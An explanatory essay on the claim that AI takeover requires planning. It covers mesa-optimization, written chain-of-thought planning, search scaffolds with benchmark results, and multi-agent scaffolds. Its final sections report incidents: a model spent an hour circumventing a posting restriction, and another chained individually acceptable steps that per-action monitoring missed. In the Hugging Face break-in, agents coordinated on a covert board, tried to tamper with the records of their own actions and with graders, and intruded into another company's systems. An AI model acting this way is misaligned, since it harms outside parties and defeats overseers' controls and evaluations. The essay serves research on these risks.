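# Planning in Written Reasoning and Agent Scaffolds, and the Claim That Takeover Requires Planning

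## The argument that takeover requires planning

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against the wishes of the people they displace. Researchers disagree about whether a takeover could happen, how likely it is, and what a system would need to bring it about. One proposed requirement is planning, which means choosing actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes. The planning premise is the claim that an AI system could take over only if something in it predicts the consequences of its actions.

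People plan in this sense every day. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes people mentally simulating the outcomes of their possible actions. Someone who wants to be in New York on Friday compares flights, anticipates traffic and sets an early alarm. The traveller does this using a world model, which is anything a system uses to predict what would happen if it took an action. Habit needs no such model. A driver who brakes at a red light out of habit is not comparing futures, and may drive well for years that way.

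Planning is central to a leading version of the case for worry. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), considers only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as military strategy or persuasion, and that make and execute plans based on models of the world. Those models must also represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people, a property Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. His six premises run from the claim that such systems will become feasible by 2070, through the difficulty of building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He put the probability that all six are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and above 10 per cent in May 2022. The worry rests on an incentive to gain power. Power helps with a great many objectives,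 so a system that compares possible futures may well favour those in which it holds more power.

### The premise in steps

Set out in full, the reasoning behind the planning premise goes like this:

1. No AI system has ever taken over. The training data therefore hold no successful example to copy, and training has never rewarded one.
2. Habits and imitation reproduce what worked, or what people did, in situations like those of training. They do not reach a takeover.
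3. Something must therefore select the steps of a takeover by their predicted consequences.
4. Selecting by predicted consequences takes predictions, so something in the system must make them.

Developers train language models on histories and novels that contain many coups and rebellious machines. This is compatible with step 1, because the data don't show which actions by an AI system would succeed against real institutions and people who resist.

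Most of the weight falls on step 2. Abram Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, puts the thought behind it as a question: why would a neural network memorize highly effective strategies for an objective on which nobody trained it? Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, offer a small model of why habit might run out. Training can spend its effort on tuning fixed responses, or on producing a network that searches for a good response each time it runs. Suppose the environment contains N situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Let P be the optimization power that training applies, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Let x be the bits of search that the trained network performs when it meets a situation, and f(x) the bits of training needed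 to install that search. The remainder, P − f(x), has to spread over all N situations, while the search works at full strength on whichever one comes up. Each situation then gets a total of

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Let P be 1,000 bits, and let a 10-bit search cost 200 bits to install. If there is only one situation, tuning alone supplies 1,000 bits, and tuning plus search supplies 810, so the search is a waste. If there are a hundred situations, tuning alone supplies 10 bits to each, and adding the search brings that to 18. More varied environments favour search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. A takeover would be a more extreme case than any in the model, since training tunes nothing specifically for a situation that never comes up.

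People still disagree about how far imitation can take a system. In a 2026 discussion under the LessWrong post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), one participant imagined millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. The participant argued that the models could develop whole new sciences, as people have since 30,000 BC, only if some mechanism kept or discarded new ideas according to their results, because otherwise errors would compound. Another participant objected that people do invent things, so a system that cannot invent is a bad imitator of people. If that objection holds, imitation could take a system further from its training data than step 2 allows.

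The premise can also follow more directly from a definition. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes that an AI system counts as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. This concerns what "trying" means, whereas the four steps concern what a system is able to do. The definition excludes harm that needs no planning, such as an unforeseen side effect. Carlsmith adds in his notes that AI systems might at first want only somewhat more freedom or resources, though he expects them to aim at takeover directly at some point. He leaves open exactly what counts as planning.

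Carlsmith treats the ability to plan as one of several necessary conditions for takeover. Planning must also drive the system's behaviour in the case at hand. A language model might be able to produce good plans but not choose its words by their predicted effects on a given occasion. The system must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and it must consider takeover as an option. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful, and takeover must look better than the best alternative. For example, an assistant with five minutes to fetch coffee would gain nothing from a takeover that took a month.

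### Alarm and reassurance

One use of the planning premise is to argue that a system could be dangerous because it plans. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and that another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA. They suggest that the word "tool" no longer fits once a screwdriver can plan its way out of the toolbox. The takeover scenario in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* also links planning to danger. In it, a fictional company trains a model named Alex to be a "generally competent creative planner" that can handle novel problems and make plans for open-ended, long-term goals.

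Even if takeover requires planning, not every system that plans is dangerous; chess programs plan, for example. Evidence that a system plans removes one reason for thinking it safe, but its abilities, motives and opportunities need separate arguments.

The claim that takeover requires planning can also be used to reassure people that a system could not take over because researchers found no planning in its network's weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how a network turns its input into output. Similar but weaker arguments have been published. In a later essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says people can probably get a large amount of useful intellectual work out of AI systems that are not dangerous in the way that concerns him, and his examples include systems without coherent, planning-driven behaviour. In the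 LessWrong discussion, a participant lists the claim that language models do not really have goals and so should be fine as a common argument that should be resisted.

The reassurance is logically stronger than the alarm, because if takeover requires planning, a system that does not plan cannot take over. But inspecting the weights can show, at best, that the network does not plan internally while it computes its output. Concluding that the system does not plan also requires assuming that any planning it does happens inside the network. If the predictions and comparisons involved in planning can happen elsewhere, the reassurance fails, even if takeover does require planning and the inspection was flawless.

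### Why the search began inside networks

That further assumption came naturally to people who had learned the problem from Hubinger and colleagues. Their 2019 paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of the weights. The network it finds might sometimes run a search too, with its own objective, and the paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. The paper's example is a network that predicts the outcomes of plans and looks for those that would bring about some desired result. A mesa-optimizer of this sort plans in exactly the sense used in the planning premise.

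The safety concern is that the objective an agent learns can differ from the one developers reward. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to search for routes to doors or to red things, and training would not distinguish between the two. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned to seek red things will navigate competently to the wrong place.

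For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a network is searching is a matter of its internal structure, and input-output behaviour does not settle it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably but optimizes nothing, because the optimizing was done by the person who designed it. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper defines optimization "in a very mechanistic way". Under this definition, researchers who want to know whether a network is a mesa-optimizer have to examine its internals, and a line of work on planning inside networks followed. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say their research objective is to tell reliably whether a neural network is an optimizer and what its true goal is.

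Hubinger and colleagues wrote that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, and that the limits of methods for interpreting networks would make it difficult to tell whether a given model qualified. Demski questions the definition by describing a continuum that runs from brute-force search to lookup tables. In between are methods such as Newton's, which home in on an answer in a few steps, and then calculus, which finds the answer directly. He declines to draw a line anywhere on this continuum. He argues that a network that does not search is just as concerning as one that does if it steers events as effectively.

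In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues listed "statefulness", the ability to save information and recall it later, among the features that favour mesa-optimization. A system that can store intermediate results can continue a computation beyond a single run of the network, which gives it more time to finish. Their examples were recurrent networks, which pass internal values from one time step to the next, and networks that keep stored information from one episode to another, which they called completely hypothetical at the time. Language models can now store intermediate results in a simpler way, by writing them as text.

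### Planning spread over many runs of a network

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Developers first train it to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. In a 2023 interview quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind the text. If he is right, even a text predictor has something like a world model.

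A forward pass is one run of the network from input to the next token. The network has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of computational steps in sequence.

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes for its own use before it acts or answers. Each token becomes part of the input to later forward passes, so a prediction in the first paragraph can affect a choice in the tenth.

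Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The training rewards results such as a correct answer or a program that runs, and strengthens whatever behaviour led to them. Over many rounds, the model learns to write reasoning that tends to produce those results.

An agent scaffold is software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory files and other agents to talk to. The model can issue a command, receive the result and try something else. It can also keep notes that last beyond any one chain of thought.

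Suppose an agent has to move a company's database to a new machine with as little downtime as possible. The model writes down three ways to do it, notes what would probably break under each, and picks the third. The scaffold saves the plan to a file, runs the first command and returns an error message, and the model revises the plan. The agent has clearly made predictions and compared options, but a researcher who examined any single forward pass might find only the computation behind the next word of a list. In written planning like this, the predictions and comparisons appear in the chain of thought or in the scaffold's files and messages. Unwritten planning happens in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and leaves no trace in text. Written planning also uses the weights at every token, but no single pass may contain the whole comparison.

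Carlsmith allows for agents built this way. He suggests that splitting useful agency into more modular pieces might make agents safer, but adds that his conditions still apply to the agent as a whole.

People disagree about how much thinking can be done by relying on notes. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wondered whether competent adults who could remember nothing for longer than an hour might still invent things if they took notes obsessively. Someone firmly answered no, arguing that people who had never encountered linear algebra could not develop it in one-hour shifts, however good their notes, because each of them would need more than an hour to absorb the concepts in the notes.

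## How a language model plans in written text

To plan in writing, a model states a goal, proposes actions, predicts what each would lead to, judges the predicted outcomes, chooses an action, and revises the plan if that action fails. It can finish this cycle in a paragraph or repeat it for hours. For example, suppose the agent that has to move a company's database is allowed one hour of downtime (the figures in this example are invented).

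### One cycle, step by step

The agent first writes down its goal, which is to minimize average downtime and reject any option that would take more than 60 minutes if it went wrong. The company mentioned only the 60-minute figure, and the interpretation of it as a limit on the worst case came from the model's weights. Once written down, that interpretation can affect everything that follows.

The agent then proposes three options. It could stop the database, copy it to the new machine and start it again (stop and copy). It could keep an up-to-date copy running on the new machine and move the users over (live switch). Or it could load last night's backup in advance, stop the old database and replay the day's changes (backup and replay). The text contains three short descriptions. The knowledge that database administrators use these methods comes from the model's weights, which are also responsible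 for any omissions. If the agent doesn't write down a fourth method, the written comparison will not include it.

For each option, the agent uses its world model to predict how long the database will be down if all goes well (d), the chance of failure (p), and the extra downtime needed to get the old machine running again after a failure (r). The text shows the working for some of these predictions. For example, the agent might get 50 minutes for copying by dividing the size of the database by the speed of the connection. The text probably shows no working for the 20 per cent chance that a live switch fails. The weights produce that estimate from whatever the network learned in training about similar moves.

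The agent compares the options by calculating the average downtime, d + p × r, and the worst case, d + r, for each. It does each small piece of arithmetic with its weights and stores the answers in the text.

| Option | If all goes well (d) | Chance of failure (p) | Extra after a failure (r) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and copy | 50 min | 2% | 25 min | 50.5 min | 75 min |
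| Live switch | 5 min | 20% | 15 min | 8 min | 20 min |
| Backup and replay | 20 min | 10% | 25 min | 22.5 min | 45 min |
| Live switch, after a rehearsal | 5 min | 20% | 70 min | 19 min | 75 min |

Stop and copy breaks the limit. Of the other two, the live switch has the lower average, so the agent chooses it.

The agent rehearses on a test copy before changing the real database. Moving the users over works, but going back takes 70 minutes instead of 15, because the agent first has to return everything the users entered in the meantime. The scaffold adds this result to the text and the agent recalculates. The live switch still has the lowest average, but its worst case is now 75 minutes, so the agent changes to backup and replay. The agent chose differently because the text it read had changed, while its weights stayed the same.

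Earlier tokens serve as working memory, because the model can read them on every forward pass. When the agent compares 45 minutes with 75, it can read both figures instead of working them out again, even if it wrote them thousands of tokens earlier.

This dependence on the text can also be a reason for caution about treating the text as thought. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drew attention to an "aha" that its reasoning model R1 wrote in the middle of a problem. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the word is not evidence of a sudden insight, because the pass after the "aha" differs from the pass before it only by that one token in its input.

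### Training that rewards only the result

In 2020, forum users got GPT-3 to work through problems in writing. The writer Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists their posts, followed by papers on "scratchpads" from 2021 and chain-of-thought prompting from 2022. Those models wrote out steps mainly when a prompt led them to, while reasoning models do it because of how developers train them.

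That training rewards results. For R1, according to Kambhampati and colleagues, a program checks only the final answer, and every token in the sequence gets an equal share of the credit.

Training on successful attempts can strengthen planning even if nobody grades the planning. Suppose a model writes out predicted outcomes in half of its attempts at a type of task, and succeeds in 60 per cent of those attempts but only 20 per cent of the rest. Three quarters of its successes then contain written predictions. Training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely, so the model will tend to write more predictions.

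Training also reinforces everything else in a successful attempt, including a useless paragraph, as much as the calculation that solved the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that sharing the reward equally among tokens also gives the model an incentive to write longer responses, and that others have mistaken this length for better reasoning.

### Search run from outside the model

Before reasoning models, researchers could get a similar cycle out of an ordinary language model by writing a program around it. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, did this with GPT-4. Their program treats a problem as a tree whose branches are partial solutions in text. At each step it does the following:

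1. It asks the model to propose several ways to continue each partial solution.
2. It asks the model, in a separate call, how promising each result looks.
3. It keeps the most promising few, discards the rest and repeats.

One task in "Tree of Thoughts" was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. The model rated each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", partly by trying a few calculations and partly by judging whether the numbers were too big or too small. The program collected three ratings for each set and kept the five sets with the best ratings.

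On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 7.3 per cent when it answered directly, 4 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought and 74 per cent with Tree of Thoughts. Extra attempts explain only part of the difference, because chain of thought solved only 49 per cent even when a game counted as solved if any of 100 separate attempts was right. Around 60 per cent of the chain-of-thought attempts had failed after the first equation, and an ordinary chain had no procedure for going back to change it.

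For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a version of Tree of Thoughts that follows the most promising line until the model judges a remaining clue impossible, then backtracks. It got 60 per cent of words right, compared with 15.6 per cent for chain of thought and 20 per cent for the same program without backtracking, and it solved 4 of the 20 puzzles. GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete word, for a misspelling of "agenda", and such errors sometimes led the program to abandon a correct solution. The gain was smaller on a third task, writing a passage whose four paragraphs had to end in four given sentences. Human judges found the Tree of Thoughts passage more coherent in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage more coherent in 21.

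Tree of Thoughts has the model rate partial solutions, but it doesn't require a description of what each action would do to the world. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in the same month, Reasoning via Planning, that does require one. One prompt has the model propose actions for the current state. Another gives the same model a state and an action and has it write the next state. The result is a written sequence of imagined states and actions, since the model never acts in a real environment.

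A standard algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search decides which sequences to explore. At each state it picks the action with the highest value of

Q + w × √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the action's estimated future reward, N is how often the search has visited the current state, n is how often it has visited the state that the action leads to, and w sets how strongly to favour less-visited actions. Suppose w is 1 and N is 10. An action with a Q of 0.6 and nine visits scores about 1.11, while one with a Q of 0.5 and a single visit scores about 2.02, so the search tries the second action next. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the model proposes new actions and predicts their results. The program then follows one line of predictions to its end and uses the rewards to update Q for every action along the way.

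Hao and colleagues tested this on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, using LLaMA-33B, a much weaker model than GPT-4.

| Share of Blocksworld puzzles solved | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, Reasoning via Planning (20 rounds of search) | 100% | 88% | 42% |

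The system helped the model by offering it only moves that were valid in the current state, and by rewarding moves partly for how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state met. Hao and colleagues report that, with a larger model, Llama-2 70B, and a wider set of puzzles, the method raised success from 5 to 51 per cent in the harder of two settings, though it solved only 9 per cent of the 12-step puzzles.

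Outside Blocksworld the gains were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an action was a sub-question and a state was the list of values found so far. LLaMA-33B got 29.4 per cent right with one chain of thought and 46.8 per cent with a vote among ten chains. With Reasoning via Planning, it got 48.6 per cent after ten rounds of search, and 51.6 per cent when the method also combined answers across rounds. On PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction, the share of fully correct proofs rose from 64.8 to 78.8 per cent. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes how the same model proposes actions, predicts the next state and supplies the reward.

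### Search inside a single chain of thought

Reasoning models took over much of what these outside programs did. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the change using an old scheme called generate and test, in which one part of a system proposes solutions and another checks them. Tree of Thoughts keeps these parts separate. Training on checked answers moves some of the testing into the generator, so that a model learns to propose solutions, check them and retry in one continuous text. Some researchers have taught this more directly by training models on written records of search algorithms running.

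In a single chain of thought, a phrase such as "alternatively" can open a new branch, and "wait" can mark a return to an earlier one. But no program stores the branches or guarantees a return to them, so the model has to find its earlier options in its own text and decide when to stop. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* that each chain also commits to particular words as it goes, which can make it difficult to recover from a wrong step. They built a system that plans in hidden states and turns these into text only so that people can read them, but the models they trained to write out their reasoning gave more accurate answers.

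Not everything in a long chain of thought is search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, read the reasoning that Google's Gemini models wrote while solving planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, the models often used a well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal. A model that follows this method must track where the blocks are but has little need to compare possible futures.

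### How accurate the predictions and plans are

Researchers can check written plans exactly if they describe the task in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what must be true before each action and what changes after it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 50 tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. It recorded how often a plan contained an action that was impossible at that point, such as picking up a block with another on top of it, but did not directly score the models' predictions of the next state. An impossible action usually suggests that the model lost track of what its earlier actions had done or overlooked a rule.

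Depending on the prompting method, 46 to 64 per cent of plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, and these plans made up 89 per cent of the failures. Another 2.5 to 9 per cent contained only possible actions but still missed the goal. The models seemed to have more trouble keeping track of their predictions than working toward the right goal.

GPT-4o with a chain of thought did best, solving 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks. When GPT-4o had to act one step at a time in a simulation, its best result was 40 per cent, even though it could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out. The agents could look up the current state at any time, but across all the models they did so before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognized this in 32 of 360 attempts.

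Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, which used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and lowered the success rate for three of the four models. The tasks differ a good deal from those in the 2023 work, which may explain the different result. The Game of 24 takes three steps, and a glance at the remaining numbers often shows whether a solution is possible. The solvable planning tasks took between 2 and 63 actions, and the search looked at most 18 actions ahead before the model had to complete the plan in one go. The study was also small. It ran each combination once, and none of the differences between prompting methods was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

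Its main limitation is that it was designed to test only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their cheaper versions, none of which has reasoning training. Reasoning models do much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four task sets from PlanBench, a standard planning test. Without help from a planning program, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent on average, GPT-5 mini 76.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74.7 per cent.

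PlanBench is fairly easy, since its Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks modelled on those from an international planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks, and compared language models with conventional planning programs. They also made a version of each task in which random strings replaced all the names. The renaming doesn't affect a planning program, but it prevents a language model from relying on what words like "truck" or "drive" usually mean.

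| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planning program tested) | 234 | 234 |

When the puzzles used random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognized four of the eight kinds from their structure, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training data. On the four kinds it did not recognize, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its success. The language models used far more computing power than the planning programs, which ran on a single processor core.

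These results are also evidence about prediction, because several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps and a single impossible action makes a plan invalid. If errors were independent, a model would need to get about 99.65 per cent of steps right to have an even chance of completing 200 steps. The real requirement is probably less strict, because the language models did especially well on puzzles with repetitive action patterns, where a model can repeat a correct routine without tracking every detail of the state.

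All of these tests give the model complete rules, and each action has one definite result. The database agent, by contrast, had to estimate the probability that a live switch would fail, and its estimate of recovery time was badly wrong until it ran a test. High scores on planning puzzles are not good evidence that a model's estimates of this kind are accurate.

### The objection that the text only resembles planning

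Kambhampati has been one of the main critics of claims that language models plan. In 2024 he and his colleagues argued that the models cannot plan by themselves, but can help if a separate program checks their output. Corrêa and colleagues say the newest models overturn the conclusion that language models cannot reliably solve even simple planning tasks. This result does not refute the argument in *Position*, which is about the text that comes before the plan. A model might write something that looks like planning and then produce a good plan by some other process.

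The main evidence comes from networks that the Kambhampati group trained on mazes. Each maze was paired with its solution and a written record of how A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, searched for it. Because A* has exact rules, the researchers could check whether the records the networks wrote were valid. The validity of a record correlated only loosely with the correctness of the route, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

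The researchers then trained other networks on swapped records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. These networks found routes as well as the ones trained on correct records did, and sometimes better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct records with swapped ones. Further training that rewarded correct routes made the networks trained on swapped records more accurate, but the records they produced remained almost entirely invalid.

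The length of the text did not reliably reflect the difficulty of the problem either. Given a space with no walls, one network often wrote an extremely long record, sometimes until it ran out of room. The group found something similar with Llama and Qwen models that it trained to answer questions. Models trained on wrong intermediate steps and right answers did better than those trained on right steps.

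Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that intermediate text works like a useful addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that, when added to T, makes the model more likely to succeed. Training could teach a model to write such an A for each task. On this account, A need not make sense to a person.

The experiments show that text can help a network without describing how it reached its answer. They are weaker evidence about what reasoning models do on hard problems. A network trained on swapped records learned from text unrelated to the maze it was given, so it must find the route some other way. These mazes were evidently easy enough for that, but a 200-step plan may not be. Kambhampati and colleagues take a more moderate position than their title, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggests. They accept that the text may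 sometimes have a meaning people can follow, but they think this could be a coincidence that nobody should rely on.

DeepSeek pointed to signs of reflection in R1's written reasoning, and Kim and colleagues (2026) describe reasoning models as generating "societies of thought" that shift between different voices and perspectives. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that such studies are often qualitative and do not show that these passages affect the answer.

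The objection is much weaker against Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning. When GPT-4 rated a partial solution "impossible", the program read the rating and acted on it, so the written judgements helped determine the result, whatever was going on inside the network. A single chain of thought has no program between the written comparison and the final choice. Researchers therefore have to test whether the comparison affects the choice, for instance by changing the text and seeing whether the choice changes.

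Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the solution rather than trusting the text that came before it. They cite their own experiment, in which people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its wrong answers. The database agent's rehearsal was the kind of check they recommend, because it tested the plan itself rather than the argument for it.

They also exclude an agent's commands to outside tools, and the results that come back, from what they call intermediate text, because the program that receives a command has to be able to interpret it. A command also commits the agent to an action it may not be able to undo. The agent can rewrite confused notes on the live switch, but once it tells the old machine to shut down, the company's users lose their database.

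## How agent scaffolds store, share and carry out plans

An agent scaffold turns written plans into actions by running a loop:

1. The scaffold gives the model its context, which is all the text the model can read at that point. This includes the task, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning.
3. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to open.
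4. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the context and returns to step 1.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or uses up its budget of time or tokens.

This loop comes from *ReAct*, a 2022 paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. The name is short for reasoning and acting, which researchers had mostly studied separately. *ReAct* gave a model worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions, such as looking something up on Wikipedia, and with the text those actions returned. The model could use a thought to decide what to look up, then use the result to correct the thought.

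A single trip round the loop may not include a whole planning cycle. The database agent might compare its three options once, then spend forty trips carrying out the one it chose, writing a line or two of reasoning before each command. Someone who read only the thirtieth trip would see the agent copying a file and would have to look elsewhere for the reason.

### Plans that outlast a single call

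A context has a maximum length, and a long task can fill it. Scaffolds therefore keep parts of the plan elsewhere, usually as text.

The simplest place to store a plan is a to-do file. The database agent's file might list five steps in order, with the first two ticked off. Anyone can read it, but such files tend to record the agent's decisions but not the reasons for them. Suppose the backup fails to load on the second day, after the original comparison has dropped out of the context. The agent can see the next step in the file, but not that it could lose 75 minutes if the live switch went wrong. It might well choose that method and repeat a mistake it had already caught.

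In many scaffolds, the model also summarizes the work so far when the context is nearly full, and the scaffold replaces the older text with the summary. Whatever the summary omits stops affecting the agent unless the agent finds it again. If the summary includes "use backup and replay" but leaves out the 60-minute limit, the agent will ignore the limit in later decisions. The scaffold may still have the full transcript on disk, in which case a human investigator can know more about the agent's earlier reasoning than the agent does.

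Scaffolds can also divide a task between several agents. OpenAI says in an August 2026 technical report that it trains its frontier models to launch a small number of subagents, delegate parts of a task to them and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. Typically, the main agent writes an assignment, and the subagent works on it in its own context and sends back a report. All of this is text, but each agent sees only some of it. If a subagent guesses that recovery will take 15 minutes and reports "recovery: 15 minutes", the main agent can't tell whether anyone measured it, and the subagent may not know what its estimate is for.

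On a shared message board, any agent can read what any other has posted, so a plan can develop without anyone writing the whole of it. OpenAI found that some boards started by accident. During training, agents left notes in shared infrastructure, often as external memory or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not the only agents there, and began using the same place to collaborate. OpenAI thinks this behaviour generalized from training with the official tool, where the models had learned that working with other agents is useful.

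### Trying an action instead of predicting its result

If the scaffold provides a test copy of the environment, an agent with tools can run an action there and read what happens instead of predicting it. The database agent did this when it rehearsed the live switch, and the result corrected the network's estimate of the recovery time.

In this case, the whole system did the planning. The network proposed the live switch, the test copy supplied the outcome, the scaffold stored that outcome as text, and the network compared it with the alternatives. The test copy was therefore part of the agent's world model. The agent could plan the move even though the network alone was bad at estimating recovery times, so a test of the network alone would underestimate the agent's ability to plan.

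Testing an action in a copy of the environment works only if the copy resembles the real one in the ways that matter, the agent thinks to run the test, and it interprets the result correctly. For many actions, no such copy exists. An agent can still learn about those actions by trying them for real, but then each failed attempt has real consequences.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a very persistent model that worked this way. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for long periods, and announced in the spring that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept trying, and some of its attempts went outside those limits.

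In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the challenge's public instructions to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and spent an hour getting around the restriction that blocked it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, including Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same challenge. Opus 4.7 built on the idea and credited the source. The result passed between the two models through a public web page, although they shared no scaffold.

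OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. It doesn't say whether the instructions had dropped out of the context or were still there but no longer influenced the models. Either way, a model may stop following a constraint written at the start of a plan before it finishes the plan.

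In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something OpenAI would not have approved. The model described its purpose openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so the plan was in the text, but a control that checked one action at a time would not have connected the steps. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, added a monitor that checks whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

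### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents planned the break-in. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

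In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks, intending to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a software service they all used. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

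#### A goal in common

Many of the agents had the same problem, because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board.

An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and a general method of cheating would work for every agent. Wijk and colleagues found that most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face went into three attempts to find such a method: agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, tamper with the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. The attack grew out of this work, since agents hoped to find information on Hugging Face about how the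 scorer worked.

Much of it rested on a false prediction. The agents could already produce the answers that ExploitGym required, but they had concluded from the paper introducing the test that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on deceiving the scorer they expected. The mistake spread through the board as efficiently as discoveries did. It was also hard to correct by trial, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run.

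#### Dividing the work

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 passed on its written plan and some of the work behind it by sending the new agent a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent noted in its reasoning that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of source code, so there was no need to inspect it again.

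The successor then divided up the research by sending hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

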